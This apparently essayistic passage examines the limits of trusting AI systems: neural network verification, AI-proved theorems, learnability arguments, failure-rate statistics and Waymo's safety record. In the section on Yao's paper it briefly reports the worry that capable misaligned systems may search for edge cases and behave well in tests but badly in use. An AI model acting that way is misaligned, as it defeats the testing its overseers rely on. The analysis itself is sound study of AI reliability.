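| Picture classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Artificial "lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

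The largest figures somewhat overstate what the tools can do. A network with only two inputs leaves relatively little to search, even if it has 67 million parameters. Some of the questions about VGG-16 involve changes to a single pixel, while others involve changes to every pixel.

Competition scores don't show how often the tools would succeed on real tasks either, because the people who propose the questions avoid ones that are trivial or hopeless. For the vision transformers, they discarded every picture on which an attack succeeded or a simple verifier gave a proof. A tool gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so it should answer only if the answer has more than about a 94% chance of being right. That rule suits a tool whose main purpose is to provide assurance. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines quickly computed bounds on a network's outputs with splitting the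 problem into smaller cases. NeuralSAT, which came second, applies clause learning to networks.

Since then, researchers have worked on memory and on reusing results. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard tools must fit the whole calculation on one graphics processor, so they divided it between two. One way of dividing it halved peak memory but made the limits much looser in deeper networks. Another gave identical limits, used 34% to 39% less memory on wide networks, and let them complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) started each search from the records of an earlier, similar one. This usually saved time, and it settled some questions that had timed out when the solver started from scratch. It also helped when the network had changed, which matters to developers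 who retrain their systems. Their solver was simple, though, so the gains may be smaller for the best tools.

Most of these proofs assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use, always increases with x. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at a number about three millionths larger. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. They tested eight tools that analyze a network's actual code, using 912 examples with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%.

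### Hardness, size or specification

Manino and colleagues say that the best verifiers can handle networks of more than a million neurons in practice, but that going beyond a few million remains a challenge. Deployed language models are far larger. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The vision transformers are a fairer comparison because their design is closer to that of a language model, and Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the larger of those.

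NP-hardness alone doesn't explain this gap. Salman and colleagues note that the time an exact verifier takes depends heavily on how developers trained the network. Networks trained with verification in mind are quick to check, while ordinary ones of similar size can be much slower. Part of the difficulty also comes from how a network is written rather than what it does. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a program called ReluSplitter, which converts a network into one that gives the same output for every input but is harder to verify.

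Even a fast verifier that worked on a trillion parameters could only check properties written as constraints on numbers. It could check that a model never outputs a particular password within a fixed number of words, but nobody knows how to write "never gives harmful medical advice" in that form. The competition's sentence classifiers are an attempt to express a similar kind of property in numbers. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes, such as whether or not the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier then proves that every list in a box around some reworded versions of a sentence gets the same classification. The proof covers only the small network. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the box may contain lists that correspond to no sentence.

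For language models, the lack of a specification seems the most basic obstacle, since neither faster algorithms nor larger computers would remove it. Current tools run into the models' size first. NP-hardness is most clearly the limiting factor for networks like the picture classifiers, which fit in memory and have a precise specification, but for which the tools still run out of time on some questions. It would also matter for language models if the other two obstacles disappeared, because the fast approximations get looser with each layer and the alternative is an exponential search.

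### Proof search

Mathematicians do have precise specifications, because a formal statement fixes what a proof has to establish. But as Imamura's work illustrates, a program that searches for a proof runs forever if none exists, and there is no general way to calculate how long to wait before giving up. If we could calculate a maximum length for the shortest proof of each provable statement, a program could determine whether a statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length, but that problem is undecidable.

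In 2026 AI systems nevertheless solved a series of famous open problems. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included the first proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, settling a central question in group theory. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, or "blow up", and the proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

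These announcements reported successes. After the August release, the software developer Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent similar sums on without solving them.

OpenAI's next release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, included a broad range of results and statistics on the problems the company had attempted. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

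If each group counts as one problem, the model made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the 372, or about 4% of the problems attempted. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

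A 6% success rate is remarkable here because mathematicians had failed to solve any of these problems. Such a low rate is also compatible with a high degree of trust when a computer can check each proof, because the thousands of failed attempts use time and electricity but don't mislead anyone. As with satisfiability, the system produces either something checkable or nothing useful. Proofs without a Lean version lack that protection, so people have to check them.

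### What solved problems are evidence of

Turing's theorem doesn't apply to individual questions, so it never implied that undecidability keeps machines from settling deep mathematical ones. People sometimes draw that conclusion anyway, but a single success is enough to refute it. According to Leech and colleagues, only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, which also weakens the idea that AI can only find isolated counterexamples by brute force.

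The successes can't show how hard the problems were in the theorist's sense. A problem may stay open because its solution is long or because nobody has had the right idea. Later in October an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behavior of certain functions connected with prime numbers, do not exist. Number theorists had sought a proof for decades, even though a short one existed. The model's proof took eight pages, and the mathematician Ben Green soon reduced it to five, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

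The release of 6 October also contained the model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a hardness result that Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It implies that some NP-hard problems are hard even to approximate. For example, suppose we want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 87.9% of the best possible number on every network. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that does better on most networks that people actually have.

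The unsolved problems are equally hard to interpret. A failed attempt might mean that the only proofs are enormous, that the statement can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms, or that the model needed more time. No test can distinguish these possibilities in every case. The roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no publishable progress therefore don't measure undecidability, just as the 372 groups of results don't refute it.

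The rate also depends on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a rate of 45%, about five times as high. Neither figure predicts how often the model would solve the problems a particular mathematician brings to it. A rate measured on a fixed list of problems is more informative. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem in a set of open problems, with the same tools and the same limit on output. A program checks the proposed solutions before a mathematician confirms them, and failures count as well as successes. But the resulting rate applies only to problems whose solutions a program can check, and a program can't check the answers to many of the requests people make of an AI assistant.

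## Whether learning from human data is one of the hard cases

No program can check whether an assistant has answered a letter of complaint as a sensible person would. For tasks like this, developers train a system to imitate examples of what people write. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that this approach can't produce human-like or human-level cognition because the learning problem is intractable, meaning that no polynomial-time method solves it. The hard cases in their result, which they call the Ingenia theorem, are whole distributions of training examples, rather than single inputs as in Turing's theorem.

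### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behavior a person might show in it. She must use these examples to produce a program A that fits in the K bits of memory available to her.

Let B be the set of all possible behaviors and $B_s$ the set of those that a person might display in situation s. A random choice from B is human-like with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. Dr. Ingenia's method has to find, with probability at least δ(n), a program that does slightly better:

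$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed d. If n is 1,000 and d is 2, the method may fail 999,999 times out of a million, and when it succeeds, its program only has to beat chance by one in a million.

The other conditions also make Dr. Ingenia's task easier. Her data contain no errors or sampling bias, she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with data scraped from the internet.

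The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of examples, each a string of n bits labeled 0 or 1, and a size limit k. The input comes with a promise that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which.

This sounds easy, but suppose the labels come from the following program:

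```
SECRET = ...          # 256 random bits, fixed in advance

def label(s):
    return keyed_hash(SECRET, s) % 2
```

Anyone who knows the secret can predict every label, but the labels look like coin tosses to everyone else if the hash function is as good as cryptographers believe. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. So no fast algorithm can solve it in every case, under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast randomized algorithms.

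Suppose a fast method could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem. We could give it the labeled strings, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and test the program it returned on fresh examples. We would repeat this often enough to make up for the method's low success rate, and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, the best one will almost certainly beat chance. If none exists, no program the method returns can beat chance noticeably. This procedure would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so no fast method can solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.

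The obstacle is computing time rather than data. Suppose the hidden rule is a program of at most 1,000 bits. With about 70,000 examples, we can be 99% certain that every program within that limit that fits them all is right at least 99% of the time. But finding such a program by brute force could require trying about $2^{1001}$ programs.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual use but is wrong in exponentially many situations.

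### One distribution or all of them

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objected that van Rooij and her colleagues change the meaning of D partway through their argument. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behavior. In the proof, the learning method has to work on any distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, including one with labels made with a secret key, as long as a fast program can generate the examples. A method that learned human behavior well but failed on the secret-key labels wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it could exist even if that problem is hard.

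The proof establishes this:

> For every fast learning method, there is a distribution on which it fails.

The announced conclusion is different:

> Every fast learning method fails on the distribution of human behavior.

As Guerzhoy notes, theorists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but can't be learned quickly from examples.

The proof uses no facts about people, so every step stays the same if "human behavior" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The altered proof would show that no fast method can learn to classify ImageNet, but a neural network did so in 2012. A defender of the proof could object that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas intractability is about what happens as n grows. Guerzhoy's other example, telling whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255,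 avoids this objection. That rule is easy to learn for pictures of any size, yet the proof, altered in the same way, would show that learning it is intractable.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. The formula might have only two variables in each clause, and a fast algorithm solves all such formulas. The comparison is slightly unfair to van Rooij and her colleagues. A single formula is never hard in the theorist's sense, because a one-line program can store its answer, but a distribution that covers situations of every length could be too hard for every fast learning algorithm. Human behavior might be such a distribution, but a proof would have to start from facts about human behavior in particular.

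### What "human-like" means

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem the same year in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without responding to his critique. Van Rooij also said in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that companies "won't even be able to get close" to human cognition, however much they spend on training.

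Van Rooij and Guest could reply that ImageNet is one narrow task, whereas human behavior includes so much that it may be nearly as varied as the arbitrary distributions in the proof. By "human-like" they mean domain-general. In their example, a person can play chess, reason about why her opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel. People can apply any belief to any new problem, and with pen and paper they can in principle carry out any algorithm. Van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may match people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and deny only that they can do so across all domains. They also don't think engineers could get there by combining systems for separate tasks, because a fast way to model each human ability and combine the models would be a fast way to model all of cognition, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

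This is the best defense available, but it needs a premise that isn't in the proof. The formal problem doesn't require generality, so if the proof holds for general cognition, it also holds for narrow tasks. Someone would have to prove that generality makes the distribution hard to learn, and Guerzhoy describes three obstacles to doing so.

A theorem about human behavior needs a mathematical definition of that behavior, which nobody has. Requiring that a fast program can generate the examples isn't nearly enough, since a fast program can also generate gibberish that no person would write.

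Another problem arises if the proof focuses on a hard-to-learn part of human behavior, such as people computing labels by hand with a secret key. If the data include their intermediate steps, the method may be easy to learn. If the data leave out both the steps and the key, no learner can predict the labels, but neither could another person, and nobody would fault an assistant for failing. It's also possible that people only carry out algorithms whose code is already in the training data. Anyone who repairs the proof this way has to show that the behavior they chose is interesting in its own right.

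Even if part of human behavior is hard to learn, that isn't enough for the theorem as stated, because success is averaged over all situations. Suppose that 1% of situations are greetings, and that in every situation one behavior in a thousand is human-like. A program that replies suitably to greetings and guesses at random otherwise is right about 1.1% of the time, eleven times the rate of chance. So unless such easy situations become vanishingly rare as n grows, the theorem could hold for human behavior only if no fast method could learn how people respond to greetings. Setting the bar for success this low strengthens the theorem as a claim about arbitrary distributions, but makes it much less believable when applied to people.

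### No free lunch and inductive bias

Guerzhoy's remaining obstacle is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorem shows why every learner needs one. Suppose a learner has seen six of the eight strings of three binary digits. The strings 000, 001 and 010 had the label 0, and 100, 101 and 110 had the label 1. The label seems to be the first digit, but the learner hasn't seen 011 or 111, and each of them could have either label.

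| True labels of 011 and 111 | Correct predictions by a learner that copies the first digit | Correct predictions by a learner that reverses it on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the four possibilities, both learners get one of the two labels right, and so does any other learner. For any number of unseen inputs, no method does better than guessing on average if every possible labeling counts equally. A learner can do better only if it favors the kinds of labelings that actually occur.

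The networks that first did well on ImageNet had such a preference. They apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so what they learn about an ear in one corner helps them recognize an ear in the middle. If someone shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way, the pictures would contain just as much information, but this preference would no longer help.

A proof that human behavior is unlearnable would therefore have to cover every bias a fast learner could have, including any that suit human behavior. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find a good enough bias, but no one has proved that they can't find one. Standard learning theory has a similar gap. *A Theory of Universal Learning* explains that the standard theory bounds only the highest error rate, across all possible data distributions, after a given number of examples. On a particular distribution,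 the error can fall much faster as the system sees more examples.

Guerzhoy (2026) also appeals to evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If the Earth is a physical system, a physical process has already produced organisms with human-level language. If that task were intractable, either P would equal NP or something exponentially unlikely would have happened on Earth. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that minds are too hard for any process to produce, but it's a weaker reply to the Ingenia theorem, because evolution didn't learn from a collection of human behavior and took billions of years.

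### What success on tasks shows

Van Rooij and colleagues expect critics to point to impressive AI systems. They answer that these systems' resemblance to people disappears under rigorous testing, and that their performance can't scale up to situations of real-world complexity.

The mathematical results of October 2026 test this answer better than casual conversation does. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the open problems it attempted. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, and a computer can check every step of the proofs that have a complete Lean version.

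Successes of this kind cannot refute the Ingenia theorem, because a system that fails on some distribution can still succeed on another. But they do bear on the claim that human abilities are among the hard cases. Proving new theorems is a human ability, and the results are good evidence that trained systems can acquire at least part of it.

Van Rooij and Guest could reply that mathematics is a clearly bounded task, and that proving a theorem isn't the same as behaving like a person, since a system might find the proof in a way no person would. They distinguish tasks from capacities, which are broad abilities such as reasoning or communication. They also object that people overlook the human work that makes AI systems succeed. But developers also train models by trial and error on automatically scored problems, which provides information that examples of human behavior don't. Success achieved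 this way doesn't solve Dr. Ingenia's problem, but it does weaken the forecast that AI can't get close to human abilities.

These objections don't refute a more modest claim in the 2024 paper. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs a method that provably finds it in a realistic time. Nobody has such a proof, as Guerzhoy agrees. But this point doesn't depend on the Ingenia theorem, and the lack of a proof doesn't mean that attempts to build human-level AI will fail.

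### From capability to error rates

The theorem is about imitating people, but people who rely on an assistant usually want correct answers. They trust a calculator because it doesn't make the mistakes a person would. The same inference also fails for accuracy. Learning can be intractable in general without a trained system often being wrong, because the theorem implies only that each fast learning method does hardly better than chance on some workload. A company's own workload may be nothing like that one.

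Hard questions also matter less for an error rate than for a claim of human-level ability. If one question in a thousand is as hard as predicting a secret-key label, getting them all wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to an assistant's error rate. But if people can answer even one of those questions, the assistant does not match people at everything.

Because error rates depend on the distribution of inputs, a good score on one distribution doesn't establish how a system will perform on another. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes experiments on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Transformers trained to imitate simple abstract machines learned "statistical shortcuts" that worked almost perfectly on inputs like those in training but not on other kinds. Those trained on addition or multiplication never generalized perfectly to longer numbers. These experiments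 used synthetic tasks and don't give the error rate of any current assistant, but they show the same problem as the table of three-digit strings. The six labeled strings fit the first-digit rule and three other rules that differ on the remaining two strings, so testing a system on those six again can't show which rule it learned. Similarly, a company can measure a low error rate on its current workload without knowing how its assistant will handle different kinds of requests.

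## How rare a failure must be before it can be ignored

Suppose the workload stays the same, nobody searches for inputs that cause failure, and failures are as improbable as Suzuki and colleagues proved they can be. Whether people can ignore those failures still depends on how often the system runs, how much harm each failure does, and whether copies of the system fail together.

### Failures per day

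A service that answers ten billion requests a day and fails on one in ten million fails 1,000 times a day. A clinic that sends the service 100 requests a day will wait about 270 years, on average, for its first failure. The rate is negligible for the clinic but not for the company that runs the service.

The expected harm per day is the number of daily requests times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. A service that fails 1,000 times a day does little harm if each failure is a bad film recommendation. But if one in a hundred of those failures puts someone in hospital, the service injures ten people a day. Even then, replacing it with people would do more harm if they would injure 100 a day doing the same work.

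### Failures that copies share

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 10,000 pharmacies each run a copy of a model that checks prescriptions, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one pharmacy has a failure each day, and its customers can go to another pharmacy. The chance of more than ten failures on the same day is about one in a hundred million. But if the copies share a flaw, such as misreading the label of a new drug, the same average of one failure a day could mean that all 10,000 work perfectly for 27 years and then fail on the same morning.

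Shared failures also weaken backups. Suppose one model checks another's work, and each misses one dangerous prescription in 1,000. Together they miss one in a million if their mistakes are independent, but still one in 1,000 if they always miss the same prescriptions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measured how failures group together in 18 current models. Its test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their calculated chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 86%.

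The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. If those errors were independent, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only 70% of the time. It actually did so 92% of the time, because it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. For the same reason, asking it again rarely helps. Counting a question as correct if any of four tries was right raised its accuracy only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Weaker models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

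Asking a different model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three accounted for 11 in total. This was an extreme case, but Kelly and colleagues found the same tendency in other families.

The test includes only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models got wrong, so the 2% to 4% error rates don't apply to everyday use. Human volunteers working without tools answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, so the results don't show that the best models are less accurate than people. But the tasks that are hard for people tend to differ from those that are hard for models. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for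 people and among the hardest for the models, so a user can't rely on how hard a question looks to decide which answers to check.

### What testing can establish

Suppose a company runs n independent trials of a system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the company can rule out any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

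$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To establish a failure rate below one in ten million, the company needs about 30 million trials without a failure. For a rate below one in a billion, it needs about three billion. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 4.7 billion trials to establish a rate below one in a billion.

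A company whose service gets ten billion requests a day handles three billion in about seven hours, so the number of trials needn't be an obstacle, but recognizing the failures may be. If a program can check each answer, the company can find the failures cheaply. If a person needs a minute to check each answer, checking three billion takes 25,000 years of full-time work. If the company uses live requests as its trials, its customers suffer the failures it is trying to count.

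The trials also have to be independent. *Humanity's First Exam* gave each model 544 questions, six times each. A model that gets a question right once will usually get it right again, so the six tries don't count as six independent trials. If each question counts as one trial, a perfect score would show an error rate below about one in 180, compared with one in 1,000 if all 3,264 tries were independent. Even that bound would apply only to questions like those in the test.

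Like the guarantee for the Rote Memorizer, a bound obtained this way may fail if the workload changes. But if no input becomes more than c times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of c. A company that expects no request to become more than ten times as common can therefore aim for a failure rate in testing that is a tenth of the highest it can accept. No such c exists if the new workload includes inputs that had no chance of appearing in the tests.

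### The claim that capable systems need one in a billion

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that capable AI systems will need error rates of at most one in a billion, and that checking whether a system meets this standard is intractable. If both claims were true, the rarity of hard inputs would give little reason to trust a system, since nobody could confirm that they were rare enough.

The argument for the standard starts from the reasonable premise that people tolerate larger accidents only if they are rarer. A more capable system can do more damage, so the acceptable probability of a catastrophe falls as capability grows. Yao proves that the tolerable error rate then approaches zero. But this result is about capability growing without limit, and it doesn't give a tolerable error rate for any particular system.

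The figure of one in a billion comes from a later section, which is presented as a derivation but starts from the unsupported claim that society will demand "9+ nines of safety". Only the consequences are derived: a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails on one in a billion will fail every 11.6 days on average, or about 31 times a year.

This calculation is a reason to doubt the figure. Yao describes the 31 failures as catastrophic, and nobody would accept 31 catastrophes a year. Limiting such a system to one catastrophe in 1,000 years would require an error rate of about one in $3 \times 10^{13}$. For a system that recommends films, one in a billion is far stricter than anyone needs. People still fly, although the paper puts commercial aviation at about six nines, or one failure in a million. The right figure depends on the number of decisions and the harm per failure, so no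 single standard can suit every capable system.

Aviation regulators use a similar figure as a guideline in aircraft design. Any fault in an aircraft's systems that would cause a crash should occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't fly three billion hours to check this, so they calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the independence of the backups. That method is hard to apply to a trained neural network, because nobody can divide it into parts with separately measurable failure rates.

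The proof of intractability starts from a logical formula with m variables. Yao constructs a system that takes m bits as input and acts safely exactly when those bits make the formula true. The system is safe on every input only if every setting of the variables makes the formula true, and checking that is as hard as satisfiability. If one setting makes the formula false, at least one of the $2^m$ inputs is unsafe. A checker that could always distinguish an error rate of zero from a rate of $2^{-m}$ would therefore solve that hard problem.

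The proof establishes hardness only for tolerances below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of input bits. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only when $m$ is 29 or less, and a computer can try all of the roughly 537 million possible inputs to a 29-bit system. The intractable region shrinks as $m$ grows, and from 30 bits upward the proof doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion. It therefore doesn't support Yao's statement that this tolerance is in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

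For those systems, sampling works. If the true failure rate is above one in a billion, three billion inputs drawn at random from the workload will include a failure with at least 95% probability, whether each input has 30 bits or 30 million. The method requires someone to recognize an unsafe output. It can also be hard to determine whether a rate is above or below the threshold when it is extremely close, but an engineer rarely needs to know that.

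The paper also contains a theorem meant to extend its other impossibility results from perfect safety to any tolerance above zero. According to this theorem, the systems that meet the tolerance make up 0% of all possible systems. That can't be right, because every system meets a tolerance of 100%. The paper's own simulation also contradicts the theorem, since 0.372% of 50,000 simple systems with random parameters had a probability of harm below 1%. That share is small, but developers don't pick parameters at random.

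Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results often matter little in practice, as with quicksort. Yao replies that capable systems with the wrong goals will search for edge cases themselves, that a single failure could be catastrophic, and that a system might behave well in tests but badly in use. These are good reasons not to rely on an error rate measured on ordinary inputs, and they resemble the argument for worst-case analysis when an attacker picks the inputs.

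But they are reasons to worry about the worst *input* to a given system, while the intractability proof is about the worst *system* a checker could be given, one built around a formula that is hard to analyze. A system that searches for edge cases isn't necessarily hard to check in that sense, unless someone has deliberately hidden a flaw in it.

The paper is more convincing about failures that would be unacceptable even once. Establishing a failure rate of one in $3 \times 10^{13}$ by testing would take about 3,000 years at 1,000 trials a second. That estimate follows from the 3/n rule and needs no complexity theory. A trial that ended in a real catastrophe would also cause the harm that testing is meant to prevent. For such failures, developers need another source of assurance, such as restricting what the system can do.

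### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis are a large-scale example of trust built on statistics. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The human figure is adjusted for the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, and for crashes that people don't report to the police.

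The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar result independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone.

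Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are rarer, so there is less evidence about them in some cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because its cars had no such crashes there. The 3/n rule is a better guide to what those zero counts establish.

| City | Driverless miles | Highest Waymo rate not ruled out, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
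|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than people, and the Austin record is barely strong enough to show the same. Over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes on average, but they would have had none about 15% of the time by luck. Across all its cities, Waymo had about three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58, a difference that luck can't explain.

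The human rates in these comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. On 19 April 2026, in five separate events in Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo described these events in a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which it recalled 3,871 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. Because the cars run copies of one program, seven of them can easily make the same unusual mistake on the same day, which would be unlikely for seven human drivers.

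Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo updated every car between 16 and 29 June. But on 5 November three of its cars entered an active freeway construction closure near Burlingame, and in a separate incident another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

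The ban and the crash record are compatible. Waymo says the November incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would add nothing to its crash figures. Construction closures are also a small part of all driving, so a car could handle every one badly and still have an excellent overall safety record. Regulators had reason to look at closures separately, because the safety of people working behind the cones depends on how the cars behave there.

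Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars that drove many of those miles may differ from the ones on the road today. Old miles count as evidence about a new version only if there is reason to think the update made nothing worse. Waymo's cars would have to meet about 30,000 closures without a mistake to establish, by driving alone, that a new version wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 10,000. A simulator could supply that many in far less time, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated closures resemble real ones.

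## Whether hardness explains the failures seen in deployed systems

If worst-case hardness limits real AI systems, it should account for at least some of the failures people observe. Waymo's cars drove between cones into closed lanes, but explaining that failure does not require a hardness theorem.

Failures caused by hardness should become more common as a task requires more computation, not merely as it gets longer. They should persist when developers improve the data and the training. Extra computing time should help only a little, because if a problem takes $2^n$ steps, doubling the time raises the largest manageable n by one. Ordinary programs should also be slow or fail on the same inputs. If a short program solves them in a fraction of a second, the problem isn't hard, and the cause lies in the model.

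### A fixed amount of work per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity, or check whether another system has done so correctly. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the amount of computation for each token depends on the length of the text so far but not on what the text asks for. The step that compares every token with every other takes about $N^2 d$ operations for N tokens, each represented by d numbers. Sikka and Sikka use this figure for the whole model. They found that a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed a number puzzle.

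No system can finish a task in fewer steps than it requires. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity $n^3$ or higher, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident.

Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, a computer with enough extra time can solve problems that it can't solve with less. The proof is a diagonal construction with a clock:

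```
def timed_contrary(p):
    n = len(p)
    answer = run(p, p, max_steps=n**3)   # run p on its own text
    return "no" if answer == "yes" else "yes"
```

Suppose a program p always answers within about $n^2$ steps. Then `timed_contrary` has time to get p's answer and return the opposite, so the two programs disagree on at least one input. (If p is so short that $n^3$ steps aren't enough, adding blank lines to its text makes n large enough.) So no program that runs in about $n^2$ steps can give the same answers as `timed_contrary`, which takes slightly more than $n^3$ steps. This holds whether or not P equals NP.

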